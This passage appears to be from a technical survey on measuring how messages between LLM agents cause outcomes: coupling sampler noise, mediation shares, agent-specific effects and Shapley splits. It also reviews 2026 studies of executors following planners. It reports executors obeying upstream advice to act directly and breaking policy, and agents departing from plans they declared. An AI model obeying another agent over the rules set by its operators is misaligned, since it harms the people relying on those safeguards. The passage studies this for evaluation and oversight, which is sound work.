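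If the executor answers with a single token and we can see its probabilities, we don't need to sample the action. The cheap-talk researchers read action probabilities directly in their replays. For the hosting company, the only remaining variation would come from the planner's messages, and 400 messages per cell would give a standard error of 0.015. This method would not work for an executor that reasons in writing before it acts, since its final probabilities depend on the reasoning it sampled.

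Shared noise is also less useful for longer outputs. If the token probabilities in two runs differ by a total variation distance of 0.02 at every step, even maximal coupling keeps a 100-token text identical only about 13% of the time. After the first difference, the executor continues two different texts.

The choice of sampler matters more with a full vocabulary. One common method divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive stretches, one per token and each as long as that token's probability, and picks the token where a random number lands. If an early token gains probability, every later stretch moves. Mahale tested this method on pairs of synthetic distributions with a total variation distance of about 0.18. With 32 tokens, two runs that shared the random number agreed 41% of the time, compared with 82% under maximal coupling. In a further test with 100,000 tokens, agreement fell as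 low as 0.4%, but stayed at 82% under maximal coupling.

Mahale recommends maximal coupling for this reason, but it needs the probabilities from both runs at every draw. Gumbel-max sampling, which Mahale's comparison leaves out, doesn't. Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, proved that with this method the two runs draw the same token with probability at least $(1-\mathrm{TV})/(1+\mathrm{TV})$. At a total variation distance of 0.18, this lower bound is 69% for any vocabulary size, so Gumbel-max sampling looks like a good practical choice.

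Setting the same random seed at the start may not be enough. If both agents draw from one stream of random numbers, a longer message from the planner uses up more of them, so the executor starts at a different place in the stream. Mahale avoids this by computing each draw only from the identity of the run, the step and the repetition.

### When an irrelevant step looks decisive

In September 2026, Mahale used a simulated chain of four steps to test what shared noise adds when we want to explain one recorded run. Each step takes the value 0 or 1:

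- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1, a retrieval, is a coin flip that affects the outcome both directly and through step 3.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3, a tool call, copies the retrieval with probability 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is the average of steps 1 and 3. In the recorded run, step 0 was 0 and the other three were 1, so the outcome was 1.

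To measure a step's effect, we keep the earlier steps as recorded, redraw the step, and compare the new expected outcome with the recorded one. The later steps can then use fresh noise, which gives what Mahale calls the marginal total effect, or they can reuse the recorded noise. We can also hold the later steps at their recorded actions, which gives a direct effect. The mediated effect is the shared-noise effect minus the direct effect:

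| Step | Fresh noise | Shared noise | Direct | Mediated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, irrelevant | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 2, irrelevant | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

With fresh noise, step 0 appears to matter as much as the retrieval. Redrawing step 0 also redraws the retrieval, which lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5. Redrawing only the retrieval lowers it by the same amount. Mahale proves that the two effects are equal on every run of this chain, so no amount of sampling would distinguish them. With shared noise, redrawing step 0 leaves the retrieval unchanged, so step 0 has an effect of exactly zero.

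Shah, whose software uses fresh noise, had noticed the problem. Shah's solution is to treat the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero as the point where the outcome was settled. In 60 simulated runs, this rule always picked the tool call, while the shared-noise effect was largest for the retrieval in 52 of them. Mahale doesn't count this against the rule, because when a failure became inevitable is a different question from which step's choice made the difference.

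We can also separate the steps' contributions by comparing each fresh-noise figure with the next. The expected outcome is 0.5 before any step and remains 0.5 once we know the result of step 0. It rises to 0.95 after the retrieval, stays there after step 2, and reaches 1 after the tool call. By this measure, the four steps contributed 0, 0.45, 0 and 0.05.

Shared noise has a weakness too, because it can give an effect of exactly zero for a step that influenced the outcome. On about one run in ten, the tool call does the opposite of the retrieval, and does so again if we redraw the retrieval and reuse the noise. The outcome is 0.5 either way, so the retrieval's effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. Its fresh-noise effect is also zero. The direct and mediated routes cancel exactly only because they carry equal weight. Mahale found no exact zeros at five other weightings,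 though the routes would still partly cancel. The step-by-step comparison would still attribute to the retrieval a change of 0.45, which the tool call then reversed.

A redraw can also give an estimated effect of zero when a step has no randomness. If the planner writes "run now" on every urgent ticket, redrawing its message always gives "run now", so the estimate is zero even though forcing "check first" would lower the rate of unchecked restores by 60 percentage points. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often the redraw changed the step's output.

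The direct effect depends on the unlikely combination described earlier, in which the retrieval changes but the tool call's action stays as recorded. With the changed retrieval, that action would occur only about 10% of the time. When this probability is small, Mahale advises treating the mediated effect as a rough range instead of an exact value.

These redraws all measure how one run departed from the usual. Across many runs, these departures average to zero, because redrawing a step from its normal distribution leaves the average outcome unchanged, so the redraws can't replace the four-cell estimate of urgency's effect. Mahale's evidence comes entirely from simulated chains and synthetic distributions, and nobody has yet shown how often these problems arise with real language models.

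### Why the share mediated can exceed one

Researchers often summarise mediation as a share, the indirect effect divided by the total effect. For the larger database, the share is $42/54=78\%$ using the total indirect effect and $28/54=52\%$ using the pure indirect effect.

The share is not meaningful when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. On the payroll tickets, urgency directly made the executor hastier but also made the planner more cautious. The total indirect effect was −42 points and the total effect was −16, so the share is 263%. Statisticians call this inconsistent mediation, or *suppression*, because each route hides part of the other's effect.

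Mahale's example changes the outcome of the four-step chain to 0.2 times the retrieval minus 0.8 times the tool call. In the recorded run both were 1, so the outcome was −0.6. Redrawing the retrieval with shared noise raises the expected outcome to −0.3, a total effect of 0.30. Redrawing the retrieval while holding the tool call at 1 gives −0.7, a direct effect of −0.10. The mediated effect is $0.30-(-0.10)=0.40$, and the mediated share of the total effect is $0.40/0.30=4/3$. A real pipeline could behave like this if a retrieved document supported approving a loan but also led a later checking step to raise a flag.

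Ranking steps by this share would put the retrieval above a step whose whole effect is mediated, which scores exactly 1. Mahale had planned such a ranking in a registered experiment before noticing the problem, which mediation researchers had described in the 1990s. Capping the share at 1 would hide the opposing effects, so Mahale leaves the share undefined in these cases and reports how many there are. Reporting the direct and indirect effects with their signs is simpler. It also avoids dividing by a total effect close to zero, where a small error can greatly change the share.

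### Replay noise

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same prompt even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) reports sampling a large open model 1,000 times at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and getting 80 distinct outputs. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

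The outputs differ because the server adds numbers in a different order when it is busier, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then follows from a different text. When the researchers used software that adds in the same order whatever the load, all 1,000 outputs were the same. With this software, a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. A different chip or software version could still change the output.

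This noise matters little for average effects but more for claims about single runs, because reusing the sampler's random draws no longer guarantees the same starting point. We can measure the problem by replaying runs unchanged and counting how often the action stays the same, a rate that Shah's software reports. Mahale would report no effect smaller than the differences that appear in these unchanged replays. That seems right for a single run but too strict for an average over thousands of runs, where we can measure a difference smaller than the noise in any one run.

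### Showing that a message has no practical effect

Suppose the company suspects that a new executor ignores the planner, and swapping the message causes no statistically significant change in the rate of unchecked restores. The messages may have no effect, or the experiment may have been too small to detect one.

An *equivalence test* can show that an effect is negligible. Before the experiment, the company chooses a margin, the largest effect it would ignore. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the company can conclude that the effect is negligible. If the true effect is at the margin or beyond, the chance of wrongly reaching that conclusion is at most 5%.

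Suppose the margin is 5 points, the executor skips the check about 20% of the time, and the estimated effect is 1 point. With 400 independent runs per cell, the interval runs from −3.7 to 5.7 points, so the test is inconclusive. With 1,600 runs, it runs from −1.3 to 3.3, and the company can call the effect negligible. A margin of 1 point, which Zhang and Emu used for accuracy, would require about 8,700 runs per cell even if the estimate were exactly zero. The company should therefore choose the margin based on how many extra unchecked restores would matter to it, and must do so before anyone sees the results.

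*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines an equivalence test with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. A null test for messages would deliver the same text in both cells. If it regularly showed a difference, the procedure would be flawed. The company should also test a message it knows the executor needs, such as the location of a missing backup, to check that the experiment can detect an effect.

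An equivalence test on all the tickets together would also miss effects that cancel out, as they did when half the tickets concerned payroll databases. The company therefore needs to run the test separately for each kind of database.

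## What changes over many turns in a shared environment?

So far, each restore has been a separate case with one message and one action. Zhu likewise scores a single executor action per task. When agents handle a series of tasks, though, each action can change what they read next, and later messages depend on the effects of earlier ones.

Suppose the hosting company has a queue of restores, all of databases like the larger one. A check takes an hour, so whenever the executor runs one, the next ticket falls behind and the ticketing system marks it urgent. If the executor skips the check, the next ticket is routine. Both agents respond to the header as before, so the executor skips a check 63% of the time if it ran the previous check and 9% of the time if it skipped the previous check.

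If we force the executor to check on the first restore instead of skipping, the rate of unchecked restores rises by 54 points on the second ticket, falls by 29 points ($0.54 \times 0.54$) on the third, and rises by 16 points on the fourth. These effects would partly cancel in an average over the whole queue.

The first action affects the second by two routes, because the executor reads both the new header and the planner's message about it. Each further action doubles the number of routes, so there are 1,024 from the first action to the eleventh, and only one of them contains no message.

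We can block a message's part in the effect by showing the planner a routine header when it writes that message, whatever the ticket says. In percentage points, the effects of the first check are then:

| Blocked messages | Effect on second restore | Effect on third restore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | −29.2 |
| Second ticket's | 12 | −6.5 |
| Third ticket's | 54 | −6.5 |
| Both | 12 | −1.4 |

Blocking either message alone removes about 23 points of the effect on the third restore, but blocking both removes only 28, so we can't add up the messages' separate contributions. The share of the effect that depends on messages grows from 78% for the second restore to 95% for the third. An evaluator who measured mediation in a single round would underestimate it here.

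### Effects through other agents

*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in a simulated hospital. An AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a simulated clinician accepts or overrides each recommendation. If a different recommendation would have saved the patient, it may have been a better treatment, or it may have been so bad that the clinician would have overridden it.

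The standard tool for separating such routes is a *path-specific effect*, which sends a change along chosen arrows of the causal graph while the other arrows carry the original value. Its results can be misleading over several steps. A clinician who looks only at the patient's condition seems to transmit no effect if the new treatment never reaches the patient and the AI's later recommendations stay the same, because the condition never changes. But if the new treatment does reach the patient, even a clinician who never overrides anything can seem to transmit an effect.

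An *agent-specific effect* avoids both problems by using three versions of the run:

1. Make the change, let everything unfold, and record what the chosen agents do.
2. Keep the original action and record what all the other agents do.
3. Keep the original action again, but make the chosen agents repeat their actions from the first version and the others repeat theirs from the second.

The effect is the difference in outcome between the third version and the second. In the third version, the patient receives only the later treatments that followed from the changed treatment, not the changed treatment itself.

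In the simulation, the clinician-specific effect fell as the clinician trusted the AI more. It reached zero when the clinician accepted every recommendation, while the path-specific measure remained positive. The researchers looked only at failed treatments and at alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 points, so these effect sizes don't describe ordinary decisions.

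### Agents and environment

A second paper by the same group splits an action's whole effect into a part through later agents and a part through the environment. It is Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*. Let $a$ be the action an agent took and $a'$ the alternative. Let $Y(e,r)$ be the outcome if the environment responds directly to action $e$ while all later agents act as they would have acted after $r$. Averaging over what could have happened, given the recorded run, the theorem is:

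$$
\begin{aligned}
\underbrace{E[Y(a',a')]-E[Y(a,a)]}_{\text{total counterfactual effect}}
={}&\underbrace{E[Y(a,a')]-E[Y(a,a)]}_{\text{total agent-specific effect}}\\
&-\underbrace{\big(E[Y(a,a')]-E[Y(a',a')]\big)}_{\text{reverse state-specific effect}}
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term on the right is the effect of changing only the later agents' actions. The reverse state-specific effect is the effect of starting from the fully changed run and undoing the environment's direct response to the new action. Subtracting it therefore adds the environment's contribution.

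The proof only adds and subtracts $E[Y(a,a')]$. The result is the earlier split into a pure indirect effect and a total direct effect, with all later actions as the mediator. As before, two pure effects would not add up to the total effect if the two parts interacted.

In the worked example, the clinician accepted the AI's recommendation of a mechanical ventilator at step 10, and the treatment failed. Drugs that raise blood pressure would have had an 82% chance of success. The agent-specific effect was 0.374, or 45.6% of the total effect, and the other 0.446 (54.4%) came through the patient's state. So if the patient had still been put on the ventilator at step 10, but both agents had then acted as they would have after the drugs, the chance of success would have been 37.4%.

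This affects how blame is assigned. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that a clinician who had never worked with this version of the AI might not be expected to predict its responses, and would then bear 73.5% of the blame. The remaining 26.5% is the AI's share of the effect, which leaves 19.1% for the clinician's own later responses.

### Noise monotonicity

Neither logs nor ordinary experiments can identify these effects. In the third version of the run, the clinician repeats a response to a patient who received the new treatment, while the outcome depends on how the same patient fared under the old treatment. We therefore need to know how one patient would have responded to both treatments. Confounders that the treatment affects raised the same problem earlier.

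Both papers solve it by assuming *noise monotonicity*. Each variable's possible values have a fixed order, and a larger random noise draw never gives a value earlier in that order. For example, if a patient's condition can be poor, fair or good, a larger draw never makes it worse, whatever the treatment. We can then use the noise in a recorded run to learn something about what would have happened under another action.

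Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that this assumption doesn't restrict how a system can behave. For any choice of order and any set of observed probabilities, some noise-monotonic model reproduces those probabilities. So we can't use ordinary data to determine which order is right, even though different orders can give different answers.

Suppose the executor is equally likely to check or restore directly after one message, and equally likely to restore directly or wait after another. In a recorded run, it read the first message and restored directly. Had it read the second message instead, it would have waited if the actions are ordered "check, restore, wait", but still restored directly if they are ordered "restore, check, wait".

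In a test with six agents moving through a graph, some wrong orders caused large errors. In the sepsis simulation, five other randomly chosen orders gave similar averages, but this isn't reassuring for a claim about a single patient. Free text has no natural order. An evaluator who controls the sampler can rerun the agents with their recorded noise instead of choosing an order, but would still need an assumption about any randomness in the environment.

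### A planner with no share of the effect

Triantafyllou and colleagues also divide the agent-specific effect among individual agents. Adding up each agent's separate effect doesn't work, and in the sepsis simulation the sum differed from the joint effect by up to 95%. They use the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory that switches the agents to their changed actions one at a time and averages what each one adds over all possible orders. For a planner $P$ and an executor $E$, the planner's share is

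$$\phi_P=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{ASE}(P)+\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ASE}(P,E)-\mathrm{ASE}(E)\big],$$

where ASE is the agent-specific effect through the agents in brackets. The shares always add up to the joint effect. The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents, although approximations need far fewer runs.

The paper tests this method in a grid world where an LLM planner instructs two actors, small neural networks trained to follow its instructions. The actors pick up coloured objects and deliver them for a reward. On the way they cross coloured cells with random penalties, which are much smaller for an actor carrying an object of the same colour.

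In the original run, both actors followed instructions to deliver pink objects, and the total reward was 183.2. The researchers then made the second actor disobey and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point, and one sampled run earned 199.0.

The Shapley split assigned the whole agent-specific effect to the second actor, although that actor turned towards the green delivery point because the planner told it to. The first actor received nothing because its behaviour hadn't changed. The planner's behaviour had changed, but it also received nothing because it can't act on the environment directly. When the second actor's moves are held fixed, a new instruction has no effect, and when its moves are switched, they already include its response to the instruction.

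This effect was also negative. In the calculation through agents alone, the second actor takes the green route but receives penalties as if it were carrying the pink object. Based on the published reward table, the total without discounting is at most 134, even with the luckiest penalties, compared with 183.2 in the original run. The new instruction helped only because the actor was carrying a green object. A percentage split like the one for sepsis would make little sense here.

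In a second experiment, the researchers changed the planner's instruction to the second actor to "pick up the green object". The total effect was the same as before, but all of it came through agents, specifically through the second actor's response. One sampled run earned 209.0. The actor made the same moves as in the run that earned 199.0, so the 10-point gap comes entirely from random penalties.

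The estimates agreed with the exact values, which the researchers could calculate because this world was small. The experiment shows that the method works there, but it provides little evidence about how readily agents follow messages, because the actors had been trained to obey.

### From agents to messages

In the queue of restores, effects through agents differ from effects through messages. The first check raises the rate of unchecked second restores by 54 points. Only the executor's action determines whether the second restore goes unchecked, so all 54 points are agent-specific and the Shapley split assigns them to the executor. Yet the planner's message accounts for 28 or 42 of those points, depending on the order of the split. The executor's recorded actions combine its response to the message with its response to the header.

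The split also depends on how the model represents one agent obeying another's recommendation. In the sepsis simulation, a clinician who accepts a recommendation takes no action and the AI's treatment goes ahead, so a fully obedient clinician transmits no effect. In the grid world, an obedient actor has to carry out the instruction itself, so it receives the whole effect.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of the messages by using the two copies of the environment described earlier. The receiver gets the message written after the change, but everything else it reads is the same as in the original run. It must choose its own action instead of repeating a recorded one. With many turns, the experimenter must also decide beforehand whether later messages may respond to what happens next.

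In the queue, delivering the second ticket's urgent message to an executor with a routine header raises the rate of unchecked second restores by 28 points. The rate of unchecked third restores then falls by 15 points if the planner's next message can respond to the new header, but by only 3 points if we block that message. Both decreases are effects of the second ticket's message, so a report has to state what happened to later messages.

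We can divide an effect among messages by applying the Shapley value to them directly. In the earlier table, blocking both messages removed 27.7 points of the effect on the third restore. The two messages contribute equally, so each gets 13.9 points.

Deleting an agent isn't a substitute for this method. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that a deletion changes what every later agent reads, so it measures the value of the agent's presence, not of the particular message it sent. The boundary between message and environment also isn't always clear. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) models a discussion as a shared state that accumulates every message, so agents that join later can still read an earlier post. The experimenter would then need to replace the post for one agent and leave it in place for the others.

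Researchers have carried out parts of this programme. Meng and colleagues kept the earlier conversation fixed and removed or scrambled one message at a time. For Qwen3-4B, 5.7% of messages corrected the receiver's answer and 1.2% introduced an error. The study measured each message's effect only on the next answer. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* calls such effects open-loop, and calls those that appear when the game continues closed-loop. One of its experiments pairs each possible last move by the partner with each of two standard messages, one cooperative and one selfish. A partner's messages and moves are normally correlated, and this pairing separates their effects.

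In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tracked how an error carried over several turns in conversations with a single assistant that had long-term memory. They replaced one of the assistant's answers with a version containing an error. In three separate runs, they let the error enter the assistant's memory, influence the user's next question, or do both. A fourth run contained no error. Across 144 conversations, errors carried through memory lasted longer than those carried through the user's questions. Repairing the memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, repairing the questions removed 27.5%, and repairing both removed 98.3%.

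The effects of the two repairs are nearly additive, so the routes apparently interacted little. But the researchers controlled only where the error first entered. An error that began in a question could still reach the memory later, so the two figures don't fully separate what passed through memory from what passed through questions. The same design would suit a planner that writes both to the executor and to a shared incident log.

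### Spread through a network

With more agents, influence also depends on who reads whom. In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) connected six GPT-3.5 agents in patterns ranging from a chain to a full network, in which every pair was connected. They made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 exam questions that the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had got wrong. They then counted how often the team's final answer flipped.

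Errors spread up to 19% less in a chain than in the full network, but right answers spread 10.5% more in the full network. Accuracy was highest for patterns between these two.

These scores give less weight to agents with many connections, so the difference in how often answers flipped was probably larger. They would also count flips that would have happened in a rerun without the intervention. The intervention changes one agent's prompt and lets the rest of the run proceed from there, so it measures that agent's total effect on the team, including anything other agents pass on, rather than the effect of one message.

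*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tried to separate direct from relayed influence. In 4,400 simulated runs, networks of 18 to 42 agents discussed a policy statement for ten rounds. Each network had either one persuader or two on opposite sides. After every round, the researchers measured each agent's view on a scale from 0 to 1 and logged which posts it had seen and who wrote them.

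With two persuaders, each direct exposure to a persuader's post was associated with a small shift towards that persuader's side in all four models tested. Over a whole run, these shifts added up to 0.16 to 0.26 for one side and 0.22 to 0.32 for the other. Posts relayed by ordinary agents usually had a much weaker association with shifts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, relayed posts from the second persuader had about the same association per exposure as direct ones.

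With one persuader, the number of exposures predicted almost nothing, even though 69% to 83% of agents in the sparser networks moved towards the persuader's view. Perhaps most agents saw the persuader about equally often, which would leave little variation in exposure for the regression. In any case, a coefficient near zero doesn't show that the persuader had no influence.

The researchers describe all these figures as associations, not randomised effects. An agent's place in the network determined both its starting view and what it was likely to read, so their effects are hard to separate. Replacing some relayed posts at random would give stronger evidence.

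A lone persuader had less influence in the densest network, where only 22% to 52% of agents moved towards its view. This seems to conflict with Shen and colleagues' finding that errors spread more easily in dense networks. Agents in the persuasion study read a feed of limited length, so posts from many other agents may have crowded out the persuader's. But only one of the five networks was dense, so some other feature of that network may explain the result.

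Counting how many agents repeat a claim can overstate or understate its influence. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines false consensus as an error that stays above a set level of adoption for several rounds. Some agents might have made the same error without reading it, so measuring its spread also requires runs in which nobody introduces it. Agents may also change their views without saying so. In the persuasion study, outright reversals appeared in 0.18% of the agents' messages and softened positions in 12.4%, so a search of the text alone would have missed much of the change in their views.

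## Does the plan change what the executor does?

The hosting company example assumes that the executor skips the check more often after "run now" than after "check first". In 2026, several groups measured how real executors respond to plans and recommendations. Estimating natural direct and indirect effects requires the four cells described earlier, one for each combination of the input versions that the planner and the executor read. Most of these groups ran only one cell and varied the message within it.

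### Real, hidden and placebo messages

Zhu's SwarmSafe-Delta, from November 2026, is the experiment closest to the hosting example. Each task is an office procedure, such as making a payment or changing access rights, and a policy sets a prerequisite for it, such as an approval. The executor chooses whether to check the prerequisite first, execute directly or do nothing, and software runs the matching script in two simulated worlds. Executing directly succeeds in the benign world, where the prerequisite is met, but breaks the policy in the risky world, where it is missing. Fixed rules, not a language model, score the final state.

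Zhu ran the upstream agents once and froze their output. The executor then received the real message, a neutral placebo in the same format, or nothing, with the same tools, permissions, list of scripts and budget each time. In the main comparison, the safe script was on the executor's list, so it could choose that script without advice. Four models (Claude Sonnet 5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3 Next and Nemotron 3 Super) each ran 48 tasks five times, for 960 matched blocks. Teams of two had a planner and an executor, while teams of four had two specialists, a coordinator and an executor.

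| | Real message | Placebo | Hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team of four, violations in the risky world | 21.4% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| Team of four, success in the benign world | 96.5% | 65.9% | 55.9% |
| Team of two, violations in the risky world | 31.7% | 4.7% | 0.9% |
| Team of two, success in the benign world | 97.1% | 66.7% | 56.9% |

In teams of four, the real message raised violations by 16.4 points compared with the placebo (95% confidence interval 13.1 to 19.5) and by 20.3 points compared with silence (18.2 to 22.4).

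Executors without a message broke the policy less often partly because they did less. Zhu reran the executor on 959 of the frozen messages from teams of four and counted its choices:

| Message | Check, then execute | Execute directly | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 702 | 218 | 39 |
| Neutral replacement | 606 | 60 | 293 |

With the original message, the executor did nothing in 254 fewer cases, ran the check in 96 more, and executed directly in 158 more. The messages therefore raised safe completion in the risky world from 63.2% to 73.2%, and violations from 6.3% to 22.7%.

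In a separate set of 12 tasks, the executor didn't know where to look up the prerequisite, and the upstream message told it. The executor safely completed 88.7% of these tasks with the real message, 22.1% with a placebo and 14.6% with no message. Compared with no message, the real message raised safe completion by 74.2 points and cut violations from 10.0% to zero. When the message gave the wrong route, the executor completed the task in only one of 240 runs, so the effect would be 88 points if measured against the wrong-route message.

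Zhu built these tasks so that the executor would need the message. The results show that the method can detect a large effect, but not how often executors in real use depend on a planner. The interval around 74.2 points, from 66.7 to 81.2, is also based on only 12 tasks.

### What the message recommended

Zhu could identify the recommended action in 933 of the 959 messages. One recommended doing nothing, and the others divide as follows:

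| Recommendation | Messages | Violations with the original | Violations with the neutral replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check first | 713 | 0 | 39 |
| Execute directly | 219 | 218 | 21 |

Advice to execute directly raised violations by 90 points, and advice to check lowered them by 5.5. The average increase of about 16.5 points therefore depends on how often the upstream agents gave each kind of advice. With the same two effects, messages would reduce violations on balance if fewer than about 6% of them recommended direct execution.

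Comparisons within a row are reliable because the task and the frozen upstream work are the same. Comparing the two rows is less reliable, since the upstream agents may have recommended direct execution on particular kinds of task. Zhu therefore inserted chosen recommendations in a subset of 192 cases. Safe recommendations lowered the violation rate and openly risky ones raised it, which supports the same conclusion.

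Differences between the models mostly reflect the advice they wrote:

| Model | Messages recommending direct execution | Change in violations | Change in safe completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 240 | 0.0 | +41.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 60 of 240 | +14.2 | −6.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 81 of 239 | +20.1 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3 Next | 78 of 240 | +31.7 | −10.4 |

The changes are percentage-point differences from the neutral replacement. Sonnet wrote no advice to execute directly, so we can't tell whether it would have followed any. Nemotron and Qwen gave this advice about equally often, and executors followed it in all but one case. The difference between their effects must therefore come mainly from the baseline, since Nemotron executed directly much more often than Qwen when the text was neutral.

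The message's apparent sender mattered little. Changing the sender's label lowered violations by 0.5 points, with an interval that includes zero. The action changed in 60 of 959 cases (6.3%), roughly what one would expect from sampling alone, since identical prompts produced different actions in 7.3% of Zhu's reruns.

Zhu also tried telling the executor to treat advice as evidence without authority. This cut violations by 9.4 points but cut success in the benign world by 17.7. Telling it to check prerequisites explicitly cut both by 8.9 points.

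The executor chooses one script and the software plays it in both the benign and risky worlds, so the worlds are not two values of an input. Which world applies cannot affect the message or the action, so it has no indirect effect to measure. All the runs belong to one cell, and the experiment estimates a message effect. The size of this effect may be particular to tasks with a single action. An executor that could check the system's state and reconsider might discover a missing approval before it did any harm. Zhu's automated checks tested only whether the software applied the written rules consistently, and no human reviewers judged whether the scenarios were realistic.

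### Whose plan the executor gets

Coding agents take many actions per task, and their plans are longer than a recommendation. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, kept the executor and scaffold fixed and changed only where the plan came from. The executor was Qwen3-Coder-30B, a small open model, running inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. It attempted SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and had one attempt at each:

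| Plan | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 42.8% |
| Written by the executor's own model | 48.2% |
| Written by Qwen3-Coder-480B | 49.2% |
| Written by Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% or 56.0% |
| Written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% |

The two figures for Opus come from different settings. In one, Opus handled every internal call, and in the other, Claude Code could pass minor jobs to other models. Sonnet scored 57.8% in both settings.

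Thangarajah and colleagues attribute the whole gain of 15 points to the quality of the plan. The own-plan condition suggests a more cautious reading:

$$57.8-42.8=\underbrace{(48.2-42.8)}_{\text{planning stage: }5.4}+\underbrace{(57.8-48.2)}_{\text{different planner: }9.6}$$

The first 5.4 points didn't require a second model, and they may not have required a plan either. The planning stage could last up to 500 turns, on top of the 100 that every executor had for the repair. The planner could read the code during this stage but couldn't change it, while an executor without a plan had to do all its reading within its 100 turns. The 5.4 points could therefore come from the extra exploration, the extra computation or the plan itself. To separate these, an experimenter could let the model explore for just as long and then give it a plan for a different issue.

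The other 9.6 points are a better estimate of what a separate planner contributes, although the planners may have used different amounts of computation within the same limit.

Shared training may explain part of the pattern, since a planner with similar training may mostly write plans like those the executor would have written anyway. The executor resolved only five more issues with plans from Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger model from its own family, than with its own plans, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Plans from the Claude models, which come from a different developer, added between 6.0 and 9.6 points. But the Claude models may instead just be better planners, and we would need to test an equally capable planner from another developer to separate the two explanations.

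General ability doesn't fully predict the ranking, since Sonnet's plans did better than those of Opus, the stronger model overall. Thangarajah and colleagues suggest that Sonnet's plans may be more explicit and so suit a small executor. The difference is only 9 to 18 issues out of 500, so it may not recur in a rerun.

In every condition, the planner and the executor worked on the same unaltered issue, so the experiment again covers one cell and measures a message effect. If we treated the choice of planner as the input, its whole effect would pass through the plan, provided that the executor received nothing else from the planning stage. That would be an indirect effect of who does the planning, but it would not show how much any feature of the issue affects the executor through the plan.

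### Agents that write their own plans

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (September 2026) examined whether agents carry out plans they wrote themselves. They tested three open models on household tasks in a text world (ALFWorld), two sets of web tasks (Mind2Web and WebArena) and SWE-bench Verified. In one condition, the model worked without a plan, using ReAct, a standard step-by-step loop that alternates reasoning, actions and observations. In another, it first wrote a plan and then worked in the same loop with the plan in view.

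Agents often departed from their plans. Depending on the model, they completed all the checkable steps in order in 22–27% of runs on ALFWorld, 28–45% on Mind2Web, 12–25% on SWE-bench and 42–68% on WebArena. They followed longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5–21% of those with six or seven.

These percentages are rough. A program matched plan steps to actions by fixed rules. Two people also judged 100 of the runs, and the program's agreement with them was 0.31 and 0.34 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The two people agreed with each other about as much (0.35), so it is unclear what counts as following a plan.

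Adding a plan changed the success rate by between −2.4 and +4.4 points across the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, with a rise in six and a fall in six. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it rose from 44.0% to 48.0% on ALFWorld and fell from 38.4% to 36.0% on SWE-bench. These results are compatible with the plans having little influence, or with them helping on some tasks and hurting on others. The 5.4-point own-plan gain in DCAS is larger than any of these, perhaps because the planner there could explore the code first.

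Oota and colleagues also built four executors that force the model through a particular kind of plan. With the best executor on each benchmark, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rose from 48% to 92% on ALFWorld and from 36% to 44% on SWE-bench. The best on ALFWorld runs several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result, which gives it extra attempts. It still beat three ordinary ReAct runs with the same final selection by 12 to 38 points. But these executors change the prompts, the number of calls and the control flow along with the plan. Like Li's comparison of direct and mediated advice, this experiment compares architectures, so we can't attribute the 44-point gain on ALFWorld to following a plan.

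A language model graded the ALFWorld plans, but higher-graded plans were not reliably more successful. The correlation between grade and success never exceeded 0.18. In the ordinary loop, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's plans averaged 2.84 out of 3, and it succeeded 48% of the time. The plans used by the best special executor had a lower average grade, 2.53.

### Why adherence is not an effect

The largest analysis of plan-following in coding agents comes from Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*. The abstract gives the number of runs as 16,991 and the conclusion as 21,120. Four models worked in a scaffold called SWE-agent, whose standard instructions contain a plan with four phases: navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. The researchers scored each run's compliance as

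$$\mathrm{PC}=(\mathrm{PPC}\times\mathrm{POC}\times\mathrm{PPF})^{1/3}.$$

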